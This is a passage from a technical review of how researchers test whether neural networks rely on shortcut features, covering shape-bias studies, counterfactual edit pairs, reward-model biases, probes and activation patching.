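Stylized photographs added 23 shape decisions and about 13 points of accuracy, or 0.56 points per decision. If shape decisions mediated the whole gain at that rate, edge maps should have added about 20 points and the superimposed images about 6. Instead, edge maps lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and the superimposed images raised it by 14.3. All the networks reached about 87% on clean images, so the differences don't come from some networks being worse classifiers in general.

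Other comparisons narrow down which part of the training mattered. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised corruption accuracy by 9.8 points. Blending those stylized edge maps with the original photographs raised it by another 7.2 points, even though shape decisions fell from 55 to 22. Training on edge maps before stylized photographs raised shape decisions from 34 to 62 but lowered corruption accuracy by 6.1 points. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

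Mummadi and colleagues used another network, DenseNet-121, to test whether superimposing any drawing on a photograph would have helped. Plain edge maps superimposed on photographs gave 65.0%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary photographs and 79.0% for the version with stylized edge maps. The variety of styles therefore seems to account for most of the benefit. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylizing is a strong form of data augmentation and that the increase in shape bias is a byproduct.

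### How much the edge maps prove

Training on edge maps produced more shape decisions than training on stylized photographs, but a lower shape bias by Geirhos and colleagues' percentage (75% compared with 94%), because the edge-trained network still made 15 texture decisions. The count also depends on an extra technique that randomly alters the average and spread of the network's internal activations during training. On a larger set of 400 images, the edge-trained network made 193 shape decisions with this technique and 155 without it, while the network trained on stylized photographs without it made 144. The argument requires only that edge maps raise shape bias substantially without improving robustness, which they did by either measure.

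The result held in four more networks. Edge maps multiplied the baseline number of shape decisions by 1.8 to 3, and corruption accuracy fell by 0.5 to 7 points. In two of the four networks, edge maps produced fewer shape decisions than stylized photographs did.

A drop in texture use can't by itself account for the gains in robustness either. The networks trained on edge maps and on superimposed images made almost the same number of texture decisions, 15 and 13, yet their accuracies on corrupted images differed by 17 points.

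A more serious problem is that edge maps may have side effects. They look nothing like photographs, and in the second stage of training Mummadi and colleagues had to give them a hundredth of the weight of ordinary images to protect accuracy on clean images. A network trained on sharp contours may also come to depend on details that noise and blur destroy, and this harm could have cancelled out the benefit of recognizing shapes. The superimposed images are better evidence because they produced the highest robustness with only a modest rise in shape decisions. A large shift towards shape was therefore unnecessary, whatever harm the edge maps did. Neither result rules out that shape contributed something to the original gain.

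Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found direct signs of this side effect. They trained networks of one design to imitate different "teacher" networks as well as to predict the correct labels. A teacher trained on edge maps raised its student's accuracy on sketches from 23.7% to 27.9%, but high-frequency noise lowered the student's accuracy by 35.5 points, compared with 29.6 for the baseline. When the teacher was trained on differences between two views of the same photograph, noise lowered the student's accuracy by only 10.7 points, but accuracy on sketches fell to 20.5%. So resistance to noise can rise while the ability to recognize shapes falls. The edge-map student provides weaker evidence about shape bias, because its own shape bias rose only from 21% to 27%, and the main comparisons used one random seed.

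### Correlations across many models

Later studies compared more models without trying to set shape bias directly. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 types of augmentation, such as rotation, blur and simulated weather. They tested every model on 17 sets of altered images, 5 with style changes and 12 with noise or other degradation. Models with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style changes and worse on the noise.

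The relationship between shape bias and style is partly built in, because the images used to measure shape bias are also one of the five style sets. The negative relationship with noise doesn't have this problem, and it counts against the idea that more shape bias makes a network robust in general. Golpayegani and colleagues go further and deny any causal relationship, but correlations can't rule one out. For example, an augmentation could help by increasing the use of shape, but also remove fine detail that the model needs in noisy images.

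Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) show in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that such comparisons can easily mislead. They studied 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training, and many correlations from earlier work disappeared once the architecture was held constant. Architecture had been a common cause of both the bias and the robustness, and the training method could be another. Among models trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, robustness was highest at a shape bias of about 50%. The other models showed only a moderate link between shape bias and recognition of sketches and artistic renditions. Across all 48, a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Gavrikov and Keuper say that their models can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect.

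The opposing evidence has the same weakness. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that models better at joining contour fragments into an object are also more robust to corruptions. But this ability also correlated with training set size, and more training data could improve robustness independently of it.

Researchers still make the original inference. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two training penalties meant to encourage networks to use shape. The penalties raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.3 and 0.8 points, but they left measuring shape bias to future work. One penalty, which made the network respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy, raised accuracy on blurred images from 70.9% to 72.8% but lowered it on noisy ones. Training with blurred images explains that pattern at least as well as shape does.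 *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognizing degraded images, still describes stylized training as shifting networks towards shape and improving robustness, without mentioning the alternative explanation.

### Disagreement about the mediator itself

A mediation test also depends on measuring the mediator properly, and researchers no longer agree on how much CNNs rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that images with conflicting cues show which cue a model follows, not how much it relies on each one. They removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

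Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. They used simple image statistics to estimate how much harder each edit made it to tell the categories apart, then compared edits that did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy when the edit targeted texture. However, Jiang, Luo and colleagues also switched edits, using blurring for texture and warping for shape. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, this kind of blur damaged shape more than their main smoothing filter did, so the choice of edits may explain part of the reversal.

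The shape-bias percentage also doesn't measure how well a model recognizes either cue, so it can rise just because the model has become worse at recognizing textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* with two imaginary models. One recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, the other 80% and 20%, and both have a shape bias of 80%. They built separate sets of shape and texture images and measured how highly each model ranked the correct class. Among 32 ResNet-50 models, adversarial training didn't improve recognition of either cue, although it had raised shape bias on the older test by more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape. Models that were more accurate on ordinary images tended to recognize both cues better.

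If reliance is measured poorly, a mediation test can fail even when the theory is correct. The same problem can arise with backgrounds, which is one reason to measure reliance with edited pairs that were not used in the correction.

### A matching experiment for a background shortcut

The result about shape bias doesn't transfer directly to worst-group accuracy. Noise and blur degrade shape as well as texture, so a network could ignore texture entirely and still fail. When a waterbird appears on land, however, the background favours the wrong class, so reducing its influence should help almost by definition. A background shortcut should therefore have a larger b, but how much of a particular correction's gain comes from reduced reliance on the shortcut still has to be measured.

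On Waterbirds, the second route could be a penalty on background sensitivity. The experimenter keeps the original training images and labels, pastes each bird onto both land and water, and minimizes

ordinary loss + λ × mean of (f(x) − f(x′))²,

where x and x′ are the two versions. Raising λ until reliance matches that of the corrected model gives a fair comparison. The pasted images also add new scenery, so a control run should apply the same penalty to birds pasted onto two backgrounds of the same type, such as two lakes. If the penalty recovers most of the correction's gain and the control doesn't, lower reliance is a good explanation. The response to the bird needs checking too, in case a large λ has merely shrunk every output.

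The counterpart of the superimposed images is an arm that leaves the shortcut in place. For augmentation, placebo prompts that keep the backgrounds in their original proportions already serve as this arm. If worst-group accuracy rises as much as before while reliance stays high, something other than a drop in reliance caused the gain.

Corrections that retrain only the last layer allow a third test. The experimenter estimates the direction in the network's activations that separates water from land, then exchanges the old and new weights along that direction while leaving the rest alone. In the two-weight model, suppose a correction raises the weight on the bird from 1 to 3 and lowers the weight on the background from 2 to 0.2. The probability of "waterbird" for a waterbird on land is then:

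| | Background weight 2 | Background weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird weight 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Bird weight 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

The full correction adds 0.67. Lowering the background weight first adds 0.42, or 62% of the total, but lowering it after raising the bird weight adds only 0.21, or 31%. The figures differ because the two changes overlap. Either one alone is enough to put the bird in the right class, and the simple formula with a, b and c ignores this overlap. Both figures are correct, so a study should report both. In a real network, the estimated background direction will probably also carry some information about the bird, so exchanging those weights changes more than reliance on the background.

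## Counterfactual tests kept apart from the correction

A classifier trained with a penalty on background sensitivity will almost automatically show low reliance on the background when tested on the pairs used for the penalty. A harder test uses pairs that someone else made with a different method. The same caution applies to any correction that trains on edited or generated examples, because a model can learn to ignore one editor's backgrounds and still respond to real ones.

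### Building the pairs

Pairs are easiest to build when the named feature is a piece of text that one can add or delete. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematical ones, which usually call for a Python interpreter. Every factual question carried an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a reference to a web index. The agents were then given school maths problems with and without the tag. The tag raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. In agents trained without any cue, it raised the rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the tag's ordinary meaning may account for about 1.4 points of the 39.2-point increase. Accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so accuracy alone would have given little hint of the problem.

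Photographs rarely allow such clean pairs. One alternative is to compare natural images with and without the cue, as *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) does. GPT-4 listed cues that often appear alongside an object, such as a road beside a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was present, and a multimodal model was asked whether the object was there. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized objects in 88.0% of the images with the strongest cue and 67.6% of those without it.

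Natural images avoid editing artifacts, but they differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or more poorly lit than one on a street. For each object, Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest gap out of up to 32 candidates, which inflates the average gap somewhat. They did compare their gaps with a random baseline and found them larger than chance would explain. The method is better suited to finding candidate shortcuts than to proving that a model relies on them.

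Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline for text starts with candidate patterns and ends with edited pairs. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns, and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. One rule checks whether two sentences share more than half of the words in the shorter one. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty rules. From the patterns whose association with a label held in two separate parts of the data, they kept the ten best. Three measured word overlap, which is associated with entailment. Six involved negation or absolute words such as "never", which are associated with contradiction. The last was a second sentence much longer than the first, which is associated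 with the neutral label.

Before editing any texts, they ran a screening test on the originals. For each pattern, they took the texts that contained it but whose correct label was not the one it usually goes with. If a model relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the usual label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns. But the screening test has the same weakness as a comparison of natural photographs, because texts that contain a pattern may differ from other texts in many other ways.

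The paired edits are stricter. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being told the correct label. A failed edit goes back to GPT-4o with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then average the change in the model's probability for the label associated with the pattern. They count the pattern as exploited if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than three points.

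The counts already given, nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, use this standard. Removing a word overlap of more than two words produced the largest average shift, 15.0 points, and removing negation from the second sentence produced a shift of 7.9 points. The three patterns that affected only BERT all concerned contradiction, although RoBERTa did rely on two other contradiction patterns, including plain negation. All ten patterns had looked like shortcuts for RoBERTa in the screening test, which used natural comparisons, but the edits confirmed only six of them.

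The pattern that failed on both models combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, with an odds ratio of 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that models don't necessarily rely on a strong correlation. That principle is sound, but this case is weak evidence for it. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and the average shift was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed on BERT. They estimate about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would be safer to call the pattern "not confirmed" than "not exploited".

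### Edits that change the right answer

If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good model should change its prediction, and the test will count that change as reliance on the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 accepted edits, five for each of the ten MNLI patterns and the ten they found in CivilComments. The edits left the correct label unchanged in 94 cases and properly removed the pattern in 98.

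Five of the six label failures were on MNLI, where 45 of 50 edits kept the label. These five were borderline, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer might have passed them all. Still, failures at this rate can matter. If a perfect model lowered its probability by 50 percentage points whenever an edit changed the label, its average shift would be five points without any reliance on the pattern. The measured shifts were 7 to 15 points. The label failures probably contributed less than five points, since subtle changes of meaning should move a good model less.

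The remedy is for someone who can't see the classifier's predictions to check a random sample of pairs by hand. If many labels have changed, the experimenter can discard those pairs or subtract the change that a correct model should have made. Using a language model as the only judge is riskier. On 1,350 sentence pairs, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. That figure understates typical agreement because the pairs came from ChaosNLI, a collection chosen for human disagreement, but it is low enough to justify the human check.

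Preserving the label can also hide a model's use of legitimate evidence. In two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline found patterns strongly associated with sentiment, such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and the test detected no reliance by BERT on any of them. The average shifts were 0.3 points on one collection and 0.7 on the other. The researchers had expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures. The design of the edits suggests a more specific reason. A positive review that loses "excellent" has to remain positive, so it must still contain other praise. BERT can therefore do without those particular words, but it may still use them when they are present.

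This null result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every correlation it tests, and that rewriting by GPT-4o barely changed BERT's predictions on these reviews. The result comes from a single training run.

Toxic comments raise the opposite problem. The largest shift on BERT, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so a strong response to it isn't obviously a defect. The reviewer judged that almost all the edited comments kept their labels, but a toxic comment may be harder to recognize without its insults.

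### Edits that change something else

Changing one property of a text or image tends to change others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score chatbot answers in place of human judges during training. For the test, GPT-4o rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. In the paper's example of a longer answer, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training". The new wording is also more technical and more specific, so a reward model that gives higher scores to jargon would appear to reward length.

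One remedy is to hold fixed the features most likely to change along with the intended one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make a vague answer specific, they told it to keep the length about the same. Another remedy is to measure other features in both versions, such as word count or image brightness, and discard pairs in which any of them changed much. It also helps to check that the intended feature changed. In the appendix to Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper, the prompt for removing list formatting asks for the removal of flattery, in the same words as the flattery prompt. This may be only a copying error in the appendix. If the experiment used that prompt, the two versions of an answer could differ in flattery instead of list use.

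A rule in code would catch that mistake by detecting that the list was still there, but a rule checks only what someone has written into it. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's examples, the original second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". Their list of negation words includes "no", "not" and "can't" but omits "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. If BERT had learned to respond to negation in general, this pair would understate how much it relies on negation.

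The same edit removed four suspect patterns at once, as the method does by default. Ravuru and Srivastava list this as a limitation and treat the measured shift as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. That limit is reasonable if the patterns all push the prediction the same way, which the method makes more likely by removing patterns associated with the same label. Because the patterns are removed together, the shifts for overlapping patterns should not be added up as if each were a separate shortcut.

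On toxic comments, they also removed patterns one at a time, and nine of the ten still affected BERT. Removing the tenth, interjections, together with other patterns had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect. Tests should therefore include single edits as well as joint ones wherever the text allows.

### Edits that leave traces

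A model may respond to the signs of editing instead of the feature. Hosseini and colleagues saw this when they deleted the parts of an image that showed an object and asked multimodal models whether the object was present. Qwen2-VL reported the object in 1.8% of COCO photographs that naturally lacked both the object and its strongest cue. The rate was 15.1% after they deleted the object from images without the cue. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the edited images being unlike anything the models had seen in training, but another possible explanation is that the hole preserved the object's outline. With the cue present, the rate after deletion was 35.3%, so the cue still seemed to matter, but ignoring the 15.1% baseline would overstate its effect.

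Background swaps can cancel the effect of such traces if both versions being compared contain pasted objects. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and gave them new backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in the Mixed-Same set, and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand. Both sets have similar seams, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects whether the background matches the object's class. Comparing the original photographs with Mixed-Rand would mix the effect of the seams with the effect of the background.

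Hosseini and colleagues warn that multimodal models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because its images are artificial. Qwen2-VL correctly classified 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land. Since every image in the benchmark is a composite, artificiality alone can't explain the 13-point difference, though a poorly cut-out bird might stand out more against a forest than against a lake.

A gap in accuracy still doesn't measure reliance. A closer measure comes from pasting each bird onto three backgrounds: one of the original type, another of that type, and one of the opposite type. Moving a gull from one lake to another is the control, an edit of similar size that doesn't change the named feature. Moving it from a lake to a forest is the edit under test.

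For text, a control edit might rephrase a clause without the pattern, changing about as many words as the real edit. Ravuru and Srivastava report no control edits. The tiny shifts on film reviews suggest that rewriting alone has little effect on BERT, but those reviews came from a different task and BERT had trained on different data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues handled traces of rewriting differently. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other and not with the original, so both versions carried the marks of GPT-4o's style. This removes most of the advantage or disadvantage of being rewritten, but one version has still been rewritten once and the other twice.

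General sensitivity also varies between models. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, added noise either to the object or to its background and measured accuracy in each case. Write a_f for accuracy with noise on the object, a_b for accuracy with noise on the background, and m for the average of the two. Their measure of relative sensitivity to the object is

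(a_b − a_f) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m).

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. For example, two models could both lose 20 more points from noise on the object than from noise on the background. If the first scores 70% with noise on the object and 90% with noise on the background, its average is 80%, its gap could be at most 40 points, and its relative sensitivity is 0.5. If the second scores 40% and 60%, its average is 50%, its gap could be as large as 100 points, and its relative sensitivity is 0.2.

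Without this adjustment, a correction that made a model more resistant to all noise might seem to have made it rely more on the object. A model can even become more robust while relying relatively less on the object. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes networks resist small malicious changes to their inputs, left ResNets relatively more sensitive to the background than standard training did.

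### Tests that share a generator with the correction

When one system makes both the training edits and the test edits, the test misses whatever the system missed in training. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction with this structure. An image generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

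To choose the best version of the retrained classifier, they repeat the process on validation images and count how often the teacher accepts the alterations as real changes of class. They use this measure because ordinary validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images. It is a reasonable way to choose between versions, but it is not independent evidence that the shortcut has gone, because the generator and the teacher are the same as in training. If the generator never alters the lighting, for example, a classifier that relies on lighting could still score well.

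Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction has a similar overlap with its test. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and neither showed the bias. GPT-4o then added the bias to the rejected answer, and they trained the reward model to prefer the other answer to this altered version. Because the rewritten answer is always the rejected one, the reward model could learn to mark down the style of GPT-4o's rewrites, including flaws unrelated to jargon or length. The test answers also came from GPT-4o, and the prompts that added the biases were largely the same.

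Comparing two rewrites in the test offsets part of this problem. Using a separate generator, such as a different language model with new prompts or people who write some of the test pairs, would offset more of it. Including at least one kind of edit that the correction never used would also help. For instance, if Stable Diffusion made the training images, the test could use birds pasted onto photographs of real backgrounds. If reliance on the shortcut falls on one generator's test pairs but not on another's, the fall is probably specific to the first generator.

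Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited texts out of training so they could use them to evaluate the corrected models. They argue that training on the edits would mix real debiasing with adaptation to the edited texts and leave accuracy as the only available measure. However, they used the same patterns to edit the texts and to build the groups for retraining, so their test uses new texts but the same definition of the shortcut.

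### An invented example with a control edit and a placebo

The following numbers are invented. One correction uses a description that blames the background, and a placebo correction uses an irrelevant description. An independent tester then measures how much each model's output changes on average when the background changes from water to land, and when it changes to another background of the same type.

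| Model | Water to land | Control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| After correction | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| After placebo correction | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The last column estimates specific reliance, the part of the response that goes beyond sensitivity to editing. It fell by 0.14, from 0.24 to 0.10. The placebo lowered it from 0.24 to 0.20, so 0.04 of the drop would have come without the right description. The other 0.10 of the drop is due to the description.

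The description accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.18 drop in the first column. Of the other 0.08, half is a general loss of sensitivity to editing and half is the specific effect of the placebo. After the correction, a specific reliance of 0.10 remains, about 42% of the original.

Subtracting the control shift assumes that the effect of being edited adds to the effect of the feature. If we divide by the control shift instead, the response to the background was five times the response to the control edit before the correction and six times afterwards, so in relative terms the model became slightly more sensitive to the background. This comparison is fragile, since a control shift of 0.03 instead of 0.02 would lower the ratio after the correction to four. Still, the correction could have shrunk all of the model's outputs, and measuring the response to a changed bird would help to settle this.

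### Do confirmed features make better corrections?

Testing for reliance before the correction takes effort, so it matters whether the result improves the retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of finding patterns in CivilComments while keeping the retraining recipe fixed. Each set of patterns supplied the groups for DFR on BERT. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs with their standard deviations, were:

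| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% ± 1.3 |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% ± 6.9 |
| Single words that also passed the statistical checks | 68.2% ± 0.9 |
| Language model's proposals without checks | 65.1% ± 4.2 |
| Full pipeline | 71.8% ± 1.9 |

The ten words most associated with a label were all insults. None mentioned a demographic identity, which is the known shortcut in this benchmark, so they described the failure poorly. Using them still produced almost half of the full pipeline's gain, though this share is very uncertain because results varied so much between runs. The full pipeline recovered six of the eight identities without identity labels.

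The full pipeline also had the advantage of using only the nine patterns that had passed the test with single edits, while the other sources went through no such test. With all ten patterns, it reached 70.7%. So about a third of its 3.6-point lead over the next best source may come from confirming the patterns rather than finding them, though a difference of about one point is well within the variation between runs. On RoBERTa, dropping the pattern that had not passed brought no consistent benefit.

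The ranking also depended on the training method. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the comparison with product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a small one that receives only the named patterns, so that the main model learns less from those patterns. With this method, single words reached 69.3% and the full pipeline 66.0%. For all eight identities, the pipeline's model was more accurate than the alternatives on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Average accuracy over the sixteen groups was almost the same for every source. They suggest that the better patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, which reduced false alarms but made the model miss more real abuse. If so, the model that scored lower on the usual measure may have relied less on the shortcut.

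### How much reliance do real corrections leave?

In an appendix, Ravuru and Srivastava use the edited texts to measure how the corrections changed BERT. DFR reduced the average shift by 62%, and so did a version that retrains the whole network. Mixing ordinary examples into DFR's balanced groups reduced it by 60%. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Between 38% and 48% of the average shift therefore remained, depending on the method. They did not run this test on RoBERTa or on the other correction methods.

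These reductions don't correspond to gains in accuracy. The figures apparently come from MNLI, where DFR with a frozen network did not improve BERT's accuracy on HANS and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Product of experts reduced the shift least but raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Retraining the last layer in DFR may have made BERT less responsive to everything, including the evidence it needed. Control edits and edits to the core feature could test this, but the appendix reports only edits that remove suspect patterns.

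In a case from medical imaging, even more of the problem remained after the correction. Some photographs of skin lesions in the ISIC archive include coloured calibration patches, which appear with benign lesions. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe images in short phrases, which for the skin images included "orange circular marker". They used known patch labels to select the most relevant groups of phrases, removed the 6,463 training images that these groups flagged, and retrained a simple classifier. They then inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. The patches made it wrong 74.9% of the time before the correction and 59.9% of the time afterwards.

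The error rate fell by 15 points, but 80% of the original rate remains. This may be partly because the filter missed some patches. It caught 83.4% of the patched images by the reported figures, which would leave roughly 1,200 in the training set, all showing benign lesions. A classifier trained on these could still learn to associate patches with benign lesions.

The 80% only approximates the share of reliance that remains, because the test counts changed decisions and not shifts in probability. The classifiers were also tested on different images, since each was scored only on the malignant ones it had classified correctly without a patch. If the correction helped the classifier recognize harder cases, a patch could easily change those decisions and make the remaining reliance look greater than it is. Scoring both classifiers on the malignant images that both classified correctly without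 a patch would remove this difference.

The experiment also lacked a control patch. A plain, skin-coloured patch might cause some errors just by covering part of the lesion. If, for illustration, it caused errors in 20% of images both before and after the correction, the effect specific to the coloured patch would have fallen from 54.9 to 39.9 points, or 73% of its original size.

It's also unclear how much of the fall came from the description. Nearly all the removed images showed benign lesions, so removing them raised the proportion of malignant lesions in the training set. That alone should make a classifier more likely to predict "malignant" and less likely to be misled by a patch. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would control for this, but Xiang and colleagues don't report doing so.

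By contrast, Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the effect of their cues. They had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, so nobody had to name the cue, and they penalized the agent for unnecessary calls. Afterwards, agents searched the web on 0.2% of school maths problems, with or without the web-index tag. The test is limited, though, because an agent that never searches on maths problems can't show an effect of the cue. Questions on which a search is sometimes useful would test this better.

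### When the right amount of reliance isn't zero

For reward models, removing all response to a feature would be a mistake, since people sometimes prefer a longer or more structured answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature and used them as the target. They measured how often the reward models preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often their choice differed from that of the human majority. The table gives the changes after training on examples for one bias at a time, in percentage points:

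| Feature | Preference for the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Reducing the models' reliance on vagueness and jargon brought them clearly closer to human judgement. Their preference for length fell substantially, but their agreement with people hardly improved (95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement, −17.8 to +11.0). Before this training, the models preferred lists as often as people did and flattery slightly less often. Training against these two features moved the models further from the human rates, though the increases in disagreement were small enough to be due to chance.

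The human rate also makes it easier to judge how much bias remains. In a separate run that trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. People preferred the longer answer 33.7% of the time, so the correction removed a little over half of the excess over the human rate. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, compared with 20.9% for people, so the correction removed about nine-tenths of that excess.

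Models can match the human rate and still prefer different answers than people do, so the measure of disagreement is needed as well. The results also don't show how much the descriptions contributed, because the study had no placebo arm. For a placebo, GPT-4o could rewrite the rejected answers in some irrelevant way, such as changing the names in their examples, and the reward models could be trained on those. If the models then lost much of their preference for jargon and length, a likely explanation would be that they had learned to score rewritten text lower.

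## Probing for the feature inside the corrected model

Counterfactual tests compare a model's outputs and ignore how the model produces them. Researchers can also look for the named feature in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from those numbers. To probe a Waterbirds classifier for the background, a researcher would:

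1. freeze the classifier, run images through it and record the activations h at one layer
2. label each image "water" or "land"
3. fit a simple model that predicts this label from h, usually a linear one such as probability of "water" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))
4. measure its accuracy on new images.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the background from the probed layer, but not that any later layer does so. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize the object.

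Even the claim that the layer encodes the background depends on the images used to test it. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe that used only the bird's features would predict the background correctly 95% of the time. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even when a concept's own features predict it perfectly, a probe will also use features of the main task if they help to separate the examples nearest its decision boundary. Their remedy is to train the probe on examples that share one task label, such as waterbirds only. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, provides another useful check by testing whether a probe still reads a feature correctly after someone changes that feature in the input, for example by raising a mug in the picture.

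### Encoded but ignored, and used but missed

A probe can succeed on a feature that the model doesn't use and fail on one that it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in one vision transformer they had trained to count shapes. This type of model divides an image into patches and computes activations for each patch and for an extra classification token. It makes its prediction from the classification token's activations.

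To find out which activations mattered, they used activation patching. They ran the network on two images, such as one with shapes A and B and a copy without B. They then copied the activations at one layer and position from one run into the other, let the network finish, and checked whether its count moved towards the count for the source image.

In the middle layers, copying the activations at shape A from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained A. Probes recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' patches were over 90% accurate, but copying those activations did not affect the answer. Probes on the classification token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's activations affected the answer only in the final layers.

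Part of this mismatch comes from differences between the tests. The probes were tested on the exact count from one to ten, while patching only had to change the answer. Activations that carried a rough "more shapes" signal could therefore pass the patching test and fail the probe. In images with three or four shapes, patching often raised the count without restoring the right number. The image patches containing the shapes predictably had no effect at the very end of the network, because the classification token had already taken its last information from them. The results come from one trained network and 20 image pairs, which is enough to show that both errors occur but not how common they are.

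On Waterbirds, the pair would be two images of the same bird, one on water and one on land. The experimenter would copy the activations at the background positions from one run to the other, in the model before and after correction, and check whether this changes the output less in the corrected model. Copying between two lake backgrounds would be the control. Copying an entire layer is pointless because it reproduces the other image's output exactly. Patching is therefore better for locating where a network uses the background than for measuring how much it relies on the background overall. It also assumes that the two images line up and that the network responds sensibly to a mixture of activations from two runs, which may be unlike anything it normally computes.

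### Control tasks with random labels

A powerful probe can also learn a task that the activations barely help with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. A probe can predict these tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. They call the difference between accuracy on real and random tags selectivity. For probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo, they found:

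| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

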